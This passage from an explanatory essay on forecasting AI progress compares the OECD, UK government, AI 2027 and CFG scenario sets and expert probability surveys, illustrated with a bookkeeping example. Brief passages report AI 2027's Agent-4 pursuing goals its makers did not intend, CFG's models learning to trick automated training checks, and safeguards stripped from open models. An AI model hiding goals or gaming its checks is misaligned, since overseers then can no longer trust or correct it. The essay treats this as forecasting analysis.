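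The other common objection is that ideas get harder to find. Human researchers have so far kept up by hiring more colleagues and buying more chips. Sustaining a higher pace requires research effort to grow faster than it used to, so a fixed amount of help from AI would speed up progress only temporarily. The reply is that AI labour grows with each new model, and b measures whether it grows quickly enough.

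Recent progress suggests that ideas may not be getting harder to find as steadily as the equation assumes. Davidson points out that reinforcement learning made progress easier for a time, so companies got more from their research than their effort would predict. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the recent acceleration should therefore become more optimistic about how much research achieves, since something else must have caused it. The sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which Cotra and Denain analysed, supports the same conclusion, unless it came from a backlog of ideas the company had been slow to use.

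Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner than he did before METR's study, because AI is better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He has become only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence. This difference seems right, since the study measured people working with AI, and the last two stages of the AI Futures Model concern what happens once AI can replace their judgement. Cotra observes that if the present acceleration simply compounded, superintelligence would arrive within a year, but she calls this the naive extrapolation.

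The pace also depends on companies' decisions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and commit not to pass each limit until they can understand and monitor AI's behaviour well enough. In response, Kaplan writes that, with alignment still uncertain, companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. A forecaster would therefore need to estimate how likely companies are to adopt such limits and how long they would wait at each one.

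## Building a set of scenarios

If each of the four capabilities could arrive early, on time or late, there would be 81 possible combinations, even before considering how companies, governments and employers might respond. Nobody can plan for that many futures, so scenario builders choose a few. OECD researchers chose theirs by the overall pace of AI progress. British officials combined AI's capability with uncertainties about society. AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, follows a single path month by month. These designs suit different questions, and each omits some futures that a planner may need to consider.

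### Four rates of progress

Hobbs and colleagues built the OECD's scenarios as follows:

1. They reviewed the evidence available up to October 2025 and interviewed nine experts about what could drive or limit AI progress.
2. They defined four classes of scenario by how fast AI improves until 2030: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates.
3. They explained what could cause each class and found a historical precedent for it. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster around 1960, antibiotic discovery slowed after its golden era, computer chips doubled in power every two years or so for five decades, and the cost-efficiency of DNA sequencing grew faster than exponentially.
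4. They scored AI in 2030 on nine abilities, using the OECD's scale of 1 to 5, and added projections of the length of task it could complete.
5. They wrote two variants of each class, mostly by letting some abilities run ahead of the common pace or fall behind it.
6. They listed evidence for and against each class, and a wider group of experts reviewed the scenarios.

In the Progress Stalls scenario, AI in 2030 closely resembles AI in 2025. It keeps notes but loses track of longer jobs, and it depends on people to supply context and check results. In the Progress Slows scenario, AI is a useful assistant for computer work that takes a person hours or days, but people still define each task and review important decisions. It also struggles to learn new skills once it is in use.

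In Progress Continues, people set the goals and limits, and AI works within them on projects that would take a person a month. It learns on the job to some extent by combining very long contexts, databases of key facts and frequent automatic retraining. AI learns continuously only in Progress Accelerates, where it can also pursue broad goals for as long as needed and revise them when circumstances change. The joinery could probably leave a month's accounts to AI in Progress Continues, but only the AI in Progress Accelerates could reliably keep the books all year and improve as a human bookkeeper would.

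The table gives the 2030 scores for five of the nine abilities, including two of the variants.

| Scenario | Language | Social interaction | Problem solving | Metacognition and critical thinking | Knowledge, learning and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Simple AI Agents (variant of Stalls) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Progress Slows | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Progress Continues | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
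| Forgetful AI (variant of Continues) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Progress Accelerates | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the four main classes, Hobbs and colleagues assume that the abilities keep improving at roughly their present rates relative to one another. AI's strengths and weaknesses can still change. Computer use started far behind software engineering, but by mid-2030 in Progress Continues, its projected limit is more than a month, compared with 24 days for software engineering.

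The assumption keeps the set small, but it fits poorly with the forecasters' own expectation that AI will improve fastest in subjects such as mathematics, where software can check the answers. That would widen the gap between AI's ability in those subjects and its judgement. The forecasters acknowledge that the rates could diverge, which is why they added the variants.

### Simple AI Agents and Forgetful AI

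In Simple AI Agents, general progress stalls, but developers succeed in training existing models to monitor their own work. The agents pick out relevant details, assess their strategy and check whether they are making progress. They can therefore do simple computer tasks with acceptable reliability, and harder ones in fields with plenty of training data, such as software engineering. They remain poor at new kinds of problems and at dealing with people.

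The scores differ from those of Progress Stalls by one point, for metacognition and critical thinking. That point separates an AI that needs constant help from one that the joinery's owner could send to fetch the bank statements. The OECD has no separate indicators for computer use and persistent agency, so an improvement in either has to appear under another indicator, and the score alone doesn't show which improved.

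The Forgetful AI scenario begins with breakthroughs in metacognition, creativity and vision, while memory and learning advance slowly. Long contexts, databases and retraining are poor substitutes for continual learning, because the AI can't efficiently find and use what it has stored. It can still carry out multi-step tasks and produce useful creative work, but it tends to fail at tasks that require it to retain something that was not in its training data.

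Weak memory lowers three scores in this variant. Knowledge, learning and memory falls from 4 to 3. Social interaction falls from 3 to 2, because getting on with people depends on remembering them, and problem solving falls from 4 to 3, because harder problems depend on remembering their context. At the joinery, an AI that forgot how one customer pays would have to solve the same problem every month and would annoy the customer each time. Hobbs and colleagues think that weak memory would limit language too, but they leave that score at 4.

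Working out how a change in one capability affects the others is the most useful part of writing a variant. A forecaster who lowered only the memory score, for example, would implausibly describe an AI that deals smoothly with clients it can't remember.

The size of the effects is harder to justify. Memory scores 3 in both Progress Slows and Forgetful AI, yet social interaction scores 3 in Progress Slows and only 2 in Forgetful AI. Perhaps memory improves a little in Progress Slows without reaching the next level, but barely improves in Forgetful AI, a difference that a five-level scale can't show.

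The other six variants cover AI that solves only narrow problems, simple robots, AI with poor social skills, AI with very limited physical abilities, AGI and superintelligence. None of the eight describes AI whose learning is ahead of its other abilities or whose judgement lags behind them. Hobbs and colleagues also attach each variant to one pace of progress. For example, AI that becomes better at mathematics and coding but can't pursue longer goals appears only as a variant of Progress Stalls. Evidence from 2026 shows rapid gains on checkable work and much weaker results on tasks that require judgement, which suggests a similar imbalance but with much faster progress.

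A planner could write the missing variant by starting from Progress Continues and lowering metacognition and critical thinking from 4 to 3. Problem solving would probably also have to fall for problems that nobody has defined, while knowledge and language could stay the same. Such an AI might keep the joinery's books for months without help, but record the £4,000 spent on the roof in the wrong place without expressing any doubt.

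### Crossing uncertainties

The OECD's scenarios describe AI itself, with little on how people use it. British officials wanted scenarios for testing government policy, so they also had to consider who controls AI, how safe it is and how widely people adopt it. They used morphological analysis, which involves listing the possible outcomes of several factors, combining them in every possible way and discarding the combinations that make no sense.

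GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how the Government Office for Science, or GO-Science, first did this in 2023, with advice from more than 70 experts:

1. Officials identified 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and the geopolitical context. They called these critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are both important and highly uncertain.
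2. For each one they described two plausible extremes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI responds to requests under human oversight. At the high end, an early form of AGI acts without human input, sets its own goals and improves itself.
3. They combined the extremes in every way, which gave 2⁵, or 32, possible futures.
4. They tested each extreme against every other and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, leaving 13.
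5. Experts voted for the most diverse and informative of these, and officials kept five.
6. Officials wrote a story for each, and restored the intermediate outcomes that they had left out to keep the numbers manageable.

Testing pairs is much quicker than judging whole futures. If the experts decide that weak AI could never become part of most people's daily work, they can strike out every future that combines weak AI with heavy use, regardless of safety, ownership or geopolitics. Each rejected pair removes 8 of the 32 combinations, and three can remove more than half. But one mistaken rejection removes a quarter of the possible futures from consideration.

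The June 2026 update by the Government Office for Science lists six critical uncertainties. Officials separated labour displacement from adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. They scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5 across its plausible range for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than in 2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
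|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Four of the five developed from the earlier set. Augmented Growth is new, and officials added it to balance risks with opportunities.

The capability scores correspond to three trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. An annex to the update describes them separately from the rest of the scenarios.

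| | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning after deployment | AI adapts in a basic way but retains little of the skill it gains | AI improves through stored knowledge and fairly regular automatic retraining | AI learns continuously |
| Open-ended tasks | AI is limited, and skilled people do better | AI works on a given objective for what would take a person a month or longer | AI pursues goals over any length of time |
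| Judgement | Skilled people are better at strategy, negotiation and sensitive decisions | People provide high-level direction, and AI matches the average person at most cognitive tasks | AI is better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Computer use comes early, and even on the slow trajectory AI is adept with well-known apps and websites and writes nearly all code. Officials don't describe judgement separately on the middle trajectory, and matching the average person is a low standard for a bookkeeper.

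In each trajectory, all the capabilities move together. Officials list continual learning as one of several uncertainties within capability, but they give capability a single score, so none of their scenarios is equivalent to Forgetful AI. An official who wants to know what happens if judgement matures five years after computer use would have to write a new scenario.

### The same AI, different outcomes

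The British design is strong because it allows two scenarios to share the same technology. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy describe AI's capabilities in almost the same words. In Augmented Growth, legal and social pressures and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most work. Firms mostly use AI to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many of the jobs that can be done remotely. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs.

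The accountancy college could use these scenarios to decide what to teach. Accountancy is among the hardest-hit sectors even in Slow Burn, where AI mainly replaces junior staff. In Augmented Growth, many routine jobs disappear, but new ones appear in directing and checking AI. In Transformation Economy, entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors, while demand for experienced experts holds up. A course that prepares school-leavers only for routine bookkeeping would therefore do badly in all three. Teaching students to check AI's work looks much safer, though less so in Take-Off, where people mostly approve recommendations they struggle to understand.

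The set does less to cover futures in which AI is very capable but few firms use it. The officials generally assume that more capable AI will be used more, though capability isn't the only factor. AI is equally capable in Open Frontier and Slow Burn, but adoption is higher in Open Frontier because firms can cheaply adapt models that anyone can download. Still, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4.

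The 2023 set did include such a future, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", which scored 5 for capability and only 2 for adoption. Officials later merged it with another scenario to create "Take-Off", which scores 4 for adoption. They had good reason to combine two stories about dangerous advanced AI, but the merger left the college without a scenario in which AI does bookkeeping very well and most firms don't use it.

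The officials report that only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms did. For rapid adoption, they assume, among other things, that AI becomes much cheaper than the people it replaces, that organisations change how they work, and that Britain keeps its access to foreign models. If one of these conditions failed, AI could mature without reaching the joinery for years.

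People who use the scenarios can narrow the set further. The Department of Health and Social Care treated advanced AI as a certainty and chose the three scenarios with capability scores of 3 or more. This made sense because it wanted to know how the health system should use and govern such AI. But the exercise couldn't show whether a hospital would waste money by preparing for AI that arrives late.

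### One dated path

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company that uses each of its models to help build the next. They based it on extrapolated trends, war games, advice from experts and experience at OpenAI. The capabilities arrive on these dates:

| Date in the story | What AI can do |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Agents can order a meal online or add up the expenses in a spreadsheet, but they are unreliable and few people use them |
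| Early 2026 | Agent-1 is excellent at well-defined coding problems but bad at even simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it has not played before |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain retrains Agent-2 every day, and its research taste matches that of a scientist at the company's 25th percentile |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder with a long-term memory, but its research taste still lags |
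| Mid-2027 | Only the best human researchers still contribute, mainly through taste and planning |

*AI 2027* also describes how one change leads to another. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human coders working 30 times as fast as normal. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because coding is no longer the main obstacle. OpenBrain then has its AI build training exercises for the skills the AI still lacks. In one kind of exercise, a thousand copies share a few hundred chips and earn a higher score for more impressive research.

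In the story, judgement matures because AI that is good at coding can produce exercises that teach judgement, and because models have become good at grading work with no clear right answer. A reader who doubts either step has a specific reason to expect judgement to mature later. Such mechanisms are easier to examine in a detailed story than in a table of scores.

*AI 2027* splits into two endings in late 2027. By then the fictional company OpenBrain has Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher with goals that its makers did not intend. After evidence of this emerges, a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending they do, and in the "slowdown" ending they stop and build AI that is easier to supervise.

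The split helps a reader think about what people should do once AI is very capable. It is less useful to someone unsure whether AI will become that capable by then, because AI's capabilities follow a single path until the split. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider the story up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, and think that progress during 2027 could be up to about five times faster or slower than in the story.

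### A branch that depends on AI

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, systematically crossed two uncertainties and wrote detailed stories about the results. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios that differ in whether AI quickly automates AI research and in whether one actor or many control the most advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings.

CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed important and reasonably independent of one another. Each is a yes-or-no question, so there were 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations of answers. The researchers ruled out combinations that contained certain pairs or triplets of answers, then sorted the rest into about ten types of future.

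Two of the questions concern the capabilities in this account. One is whether AI agents can reliably plan and carry out clearly defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in jobs with low to average pay, and whether they reach roughly human level on tests of agency. The other is whether agents can speed up all of AI research and development at least threefold. These are much better milestones than a score of 3 out of 5, because an outsider could compare them with test results or a study such as METR's at Anthropic.

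In CFG's Plateau scenario, specialised agents soon become useful, and by late 2025 accountants rely on them every day to reconcile financial statements. General agents still get lost in long tasks. In mid-2027 a leading company finishes a training run with five times the computing power of any earlier public model. In one ending, the new agent is only slightly more reliable, investors lose confidence and AI becomes an ordinary tool. In the other, the agent can work reliably for much longer. Four months later, another company matches it with a model that anyone can download, and hackers remove the safeguards.

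Plateau branches on a capability, persistent agency, while AI 2027 branches on a committee's decision. Comparing Plateau's endings is therefore more useful to a planner who wants to know how much depends on one capability.

Plateau and AI 2027 also disagree about how well AI agents can help build the exercises and automatic checks used to teach other AI harder skills. In AI 2027, this method eventually produces good judgement. In Plateau, the models learn to trick the checks, especially those that AI wrote, and each new field needs its own checks. METR tried and failed to get useful new tests from AI models in 2026, which slightly favours Plateau on this point. But the method succeeds in AI 2027 only once coding is fully automated, so METR's result doesn't rule out that scenario.

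### Comparing the designs

All three main projects put computer use early and excellent judgement late. They seem to disagree about continuous learning from experience. Hobbs and colleagues and the British officials include it only in their fastest scenarios, while in AI 2027 it begins in January 2027, before AI has mastered coding.

Much of this disagreement comes from definitions. Agent-2 learns because its developer retrains it every day, largely on data produced by other models. The OECD's Progress Continues scenario already includes frequent automatic retraining, but treats this as a substitute for real continual learning. Agent-3 comes closer to learning during use. It stores memories as long lists of numbers instead of written notes, and all the agents one company uses can share them. Such a memory could hold information about the joinery's customer and perhaps some of an experienced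 bookkeeper's sense that a receipt looks odd.

The OECD and British scenarios agree closely, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups had worked independently. In both middle scenarios, AI does month-long jobs under high-level direction and makes up for weak learning with stored knowledge and retraining. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, was one of the outside experts who advised the British officials or reviewed their work. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed a researcher from Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped produce the British update. Both groups also used METR's time horizons.

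The number of scenarios that contain an event isn't evidence that it is likely. CFG left out futures in which powerful downloadable models aren't misused on a large scale. It wanted to keep the set small and considered misuse more relevant to policymakers, though it didn't think these futures unlikely. In 2023, GO-Science deliberately left out largely favourable scenarios. It also left out any new action by the British government so that officials could test policies against the scenarios. Sets built this way look gloomier than the futures their creators expect.

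Scenario builders can also disagree about which combinations make sense. CFG rejected any future in which the American and Chinese governments race for AI supremacy before AI has automated AI research, because it thought AI would not become a big enough security priority. In the British Open Frontier scenario, AI has not automated AI research either, but the world has largely split into American and Chinese spheres, and cyberattacks between states add to the tension. If builders publish the combinations they reject, as CFG did for several, readers can add one back to the set.

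A dated story is much easier to check than a score. Nobody can check the OECD's or the British scores until 2030, and even then people could argue over whether AI should get a 3 or a 4. A reader of AI 2027 could start comparing it with events within months. Kokotajlo's earlier essay showed the value of this. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who missed the essay's publication date could mistake it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years.

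The reader first has to decide which details matter. In the story, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, but the forecast of when AI will master coding would hardly change if they didn't. Kokotajlo and colleagues also say that if AI doesn't acquire the new way of thinking they describe for Agent-3, something else may have the same effect. This is reasonable, but it makes the forecast harder to refute. They do say that one difference would make the story more hopeful. If the first AIs to automate research still think mostly in readable English, people could notice hidden goals much more easily.

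### Crossing the four capabilities

None of these projects lists every combination of the four capabilities, but the accountancy college could do so in an afternoon. If each capability either matures by 2030 or doesn't, there are 16 combinations. The college might reject the four in which AI has persistent agency without computer use, since an AI can't keep books for months if it can't operate the software. The college could then group the other twelve by what it would need to teach.

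| What has matured by 2030 | Combinations | What bookkeepers do | What the college teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent agency has not | 8 | Run the accounts and give AI separate tasks | Bookkeeping with AI tools |
| Computer use and persistent agency have, but judgement has not | 2 | Decide the doubtful entries | Tax rules, review and professional judgement |
| Everything except learning from experience has | 1 | Keep AI informed about each client | Knowledge of clients and their businesses |
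| All four have | 1 | Little routine work | Fewer bookkeepers, more advisers |

The rule that removed four combinations may be wrong. If an accounting package gave AI a direct connection, the AI could work without using the screen, as some agents already do. The four combinations would then be possible, but each would fit one of the last three rows, because the college would teach the same things however the AI reached the software. Grouping futures by the decisions they call for makes the set less sensitive to such mistakes.

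The college could add adoption as a fifth question to restore the future that the British update lost. It should not treat the second column as a guide to likelihood. Eight of the twelve combinations are in the first row only because the college would respond to them in the same way, and the single combination in the last row could be the most probable.

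## Attaching probabilities to scenarios

The accountancy college can now describe four kinds of future for bookkeeping in 2030, but how much it should spend preparing for each depends partly on how likely it is. The OECD and the British government deliberately gave their scenarios no probabilities, but other researchers have asked hundreds of experts to estimate how likely similar futures are.

### Why the official scenarios have no numbers

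Hobbs and colleagues don't assign likelihoods to their four classes of scenario because they consider AI's future too uncertain, and they say the evidence can't rule out any of the four. The experts they consulted mostly expected 2030 to fit Progress Slows or Progress Continues, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some included superintelligence in that range, while others doubted that AI would match people within decades.

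The experts had little confidence about when particular capabilities would mature, but they had views about the order. They expected rapid progress in agents that carry out digital work, and slower progress in metacognition, long-range planning and open-ended tasks. They were unsure whether current methods could fix AI's weak memory and learning. Hobbs and colleagues asked the experts what performance they expected by 2030, not how likely each scenario was, so the interviews could not have produced probabilities.

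The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as outside the scope of its work. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty. An insurer covering workshop fires faces a risk, because it knows what can happen and has records of how often it does. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can list all the possible outcomes, and the Office argues that more data or calculation won't resolve this. Giving a scenario a probability such as 35% could then imply more knowledge than anyone has.

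Assigning probabilities is also difficult in practice because they should add up to 100% across a set of scenarios, which requires that exactly one scenario comes true. Neither the OECD's set nor the British officials' set meets this condition. AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then stall, which falls between the OECD's classes, and the British officials expect the real future to mix elements of several scenarios. Their scenarios also leave out any new British government action on AI, so their probabilities would apply only if the government did nothing new for years.

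These are good reasons not to put a number on the scenarios as written, but the officials still judged likelihood. They rejected combinations that seemed implausible, which means they thought them improbable. They also write that AI will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030. One reader may take that word to mean 60% and another 95%.

### What a number adds

People can check a probability against what happens. If one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and another gives it 5%, the outcome in 2030 will be some evidence about which of them to trust. If a forecaster only calls four very different futures plausible, without giving probabilities, the outcome can't count against them.

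Probabilities also let forecasters record new evidence. The OECD's analysis stops at October 2025, when it was still possible that AI would stay at roughly its 2025 level until 2030. METR's time horizon for software has since grown from a few hours to about a working week. A stall at the 2025 level is now hard to defend, at least for software, but a set of scenarios without probabilities doesn't show that change.

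The best reason to use probabilities is that planners have to choose. Suppose redesigning the college's courses would cost £200,000, and would prevent the loss of £1 million in fees if junior bookkeeping jobs fell by a third by 2032. The redesign is worth paying for if the chance of that fall is above 20%. A college that leaves its courses alone is acting as if the chance were lower, even if nobody has estimated it.

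A rough probability is enough for the college to make this choice. Anything from 30% to 60% favours the redesign, and anything below 10% counts against it. If the evidence only supports a range of 10% to 40%, that range is too wide to decide the matter, and the college should look for a cheaper precaution or for evidence that would narrow it. Sarma and colleagues add that two people who accept the same forecast may still choose differently, because their aims, constraints and tolerance for risk differ. For example, a college close to bankruptcy might have to keep the £200,000.

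### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects forecasts of this kind every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

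In the first round, in summer 2025, participants divided 100% among slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used scenarios with the same names in a separate survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They summarise them as follows:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | AI shortens years of research to months or days |
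| Freelance software jobs | AI does half of those that take an experienced person a day | AI does almost all of those that take five days | AI surpasses all freelance software engineers |
| Robots | They can unload dishwashers in some homes | They wash dishes as fast as people | They can help in any home or factory |

An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are today, but nobody needs to have adopted the AI. The rapid scenario includes AI that surpasses clerical workers, so it would almost certainly include an AI capable of keeping the joinery's books.

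The average answers were:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, summer 2025 | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Economists, 2025–26 | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters, 2025–26 | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public, 2025–26 | 41% | 41% | 18% |

Different people took part in the second survey, so its lower figures don't show that experts became more doubtful. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and only 147 finished a survey that took eight hours on average. After checking qualifications, they kept 69 economists and 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy.

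People within each group disagreed with each other far more than the groups did. The middle half of the AI specialists gave the slow scenario a probability between 16.5% and 60%. In LEAP, the middle half of the experts gave rapid progress between 10% and 30%, and one expert called that scenario "unhinged". Profession explained little of the disagreement. When Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers in pairs, 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance would produce about 5%.

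The LEAP percentages are also hard to interpret. Participants predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. Murphy and colleagues report the answer, 23%, as the chance that this scenario will be the closest match. Suppose one expert is certain that the evidence will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both answer 23%, although the first is sure that "rapid" won't be the majority's choice.

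The scenarios also combine abilities that may mature years apart. If AI surpassed every paralegal in 2030 but robots still struggled with dishwashers, panelists would have to decide which scenario fitted best overall. Planners can therefore learn little from the percentages about when a single capability, such as judgement or learning from experience, will mature. For that, panelists need to be asked about the capability separately.

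Both surveys ended before much of the rapid progress of 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. This is a reason to give less weight to the 45% probability they assigned to the slow scenario.

In 2025, LEAP's experts gave a 63% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the century", such as electricity. In April and May 2026, they put the chance at 70%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

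### From the 2023 survey to 2026

The best-known survey of AI researchers is now mainly of historical interest. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023, before AI agents could do hours of software work unaided, and published the results in a journal in 2025. The medians, mentioned earlier, were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. In a survey only a year earlier, they were 2060 and 2164.

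The answers also depended on how the survey framed the questions. Some respondents gave the year by which the chance would reach a certain level, such as 50%, and others gave the chance of arrival by a certain year. A consistent forecaster would describe the same range of dates either way, but Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift the estimates by 10 to 15 years for the same milestone. A planner who uses the 2047 estimate should therefore allow for an error of at least that size, in addition to any error in the researchers' judgment.

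The more recent LEAP survey, from 2026, uses a more precise milestone. It defines AGI as a commercially available AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The corresponding date for superforecasters is 2047.

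The 50% chance by 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including that 20%, the chance by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 if it rises steadily between the dates given.

LEAP's date is no earlier than the 2023 survey's, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and AI improved a great deal between the two surveys. This doesn't mean researchers have become more cautious, because the surveys asked different people. LEAP's milestone also requires a majority of the panel to agree that it has been reached, and that agreement could take years.

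### The conjunction fallacy and AI 2027

A detailed story often feels more likely than a bare claim, because each event in it explains the next. It can't be more likely, since every future in which A and B both happen is also a future in which A happens:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found it among professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher probability, apparently because an invasion supplied a reason for the break.

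*AI 2027* could have the same effect on its readers. Suppose a reader gives a 25% chance that AI becomes a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. If that happens, she thinks there is a 40% chance that Chinese spies will have stolen an earlier model, as they do in the story, so the chance of both is 10%. If both happen, she gives a 20% chance that a committee will have to decide whether to keep using an AI with hidden goals. The chance of all three is then only 2%, even though each added event makes the story more gripping.

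The story could still give her a good reason to raise her first estimate. She may never have considered that AI that is good at coding could build exercises that teach judgement to other AIs. If she finds this convincing, she might reasonably move from 25% to 30%. The theft is not a good reason to raise it, because it would do little to make the superhuman coder arrive sooner. To check herself, she can write down her probability for the milestone before and after reading, then identify which argument changed it.

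Kokotajlo and his co-authors call their story one of many possible futures and don't claim that the whole of it is likely. They say they made it concrete because claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a note to clarify that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. According to Epoch AI, Lifland's median for AGI was at one point around 2031.

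A forecaster's most likely year can be earlier than her median because of a long tail of later dates, as in Lifland's forecast for the superhuman coder. Suppose she gives a capability a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 13% in 2028 and 9% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years and "never". Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is the end of 2029, and she sees an 82% chance that the capability won't arrive in 2027.

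The reply is mathematically sound and shows that the forecasters did not commit the fallacy. But a single year in a title encourages readers to treat it as the middle of the forecast, and many would have read the story before the note appeared. Setting the story at the median date would have avoided this. The AI Futures Project later reported, in early 2026, that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

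A forecaster can keep the benefits of both stories and numbers by assigning the probability to a milestone and using the story to illustrate it. For example, the milestone "AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028" covers the scenario in *AI 2027* and every variation of it in which no AI model is stolen. Using a milestone also makes the probabilities add up to 100%, because AI either reaches it by that date or doesn't.

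### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Forecasters who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still compare their views on what would follow from fast or slow progress.

LEAP now asks many of its questions in this form. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expects Americans to report $46 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers possible benefits, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people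 in 2050 after slow progress and 500,000 after rapid progress.

Two such forecasts may differ for reasons other than AI. People who imagine rapid progress may also imagine a richer world with more money to steal online. This matters to a government considering whether to slow AI down, though not to a bank that only wants to prepare for either future. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to condition their forecasts on a choice, for example by asking how timelines would change under a different investment policy.

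Conditional forecasts also show where people disagree. In a survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, or 3.5% if AI progress by 2030 was rapid. The median AI specialist expected 3%, or 5.3% with rapid progress. The researchers calculated that the experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. Better forecasts of when capabilities will arrive would therefore not, alone, resolve much of the economic disagreement.

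METR (2025) used a capability milestone as the condition in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. METR asked them how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027. At that pace, each year would bring as much improvement as the three years up to GPT-5.

To get an overall probability from such a question, a forecaster also needs the probability that the condition is met and the probability of the outcome if it isn't. Suppose she gives a 30% chance that AI matches the researchers by 2027, and a 40% chance of the acceleration if it does. Multiplying these gives 12%. She shouldn't assume the acceleration can't happen without the milestone, because Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace by October 2026 while people still did the most important research. If she gives the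 acceleration a 5% chance in the remaining 70% of cases, that adds 3.5 percentage points, for a total of 15.5%.

### A tree for the accountancy college

A conditional tree extends this to several questions in a row. Each answer opens a branch with its own probabilities for the next question. The college could first ask whether AI will reach the bookkeeping milestone, a year of accounts without a material error, by the end of 2028. Suppose it gives this a 35% chance.

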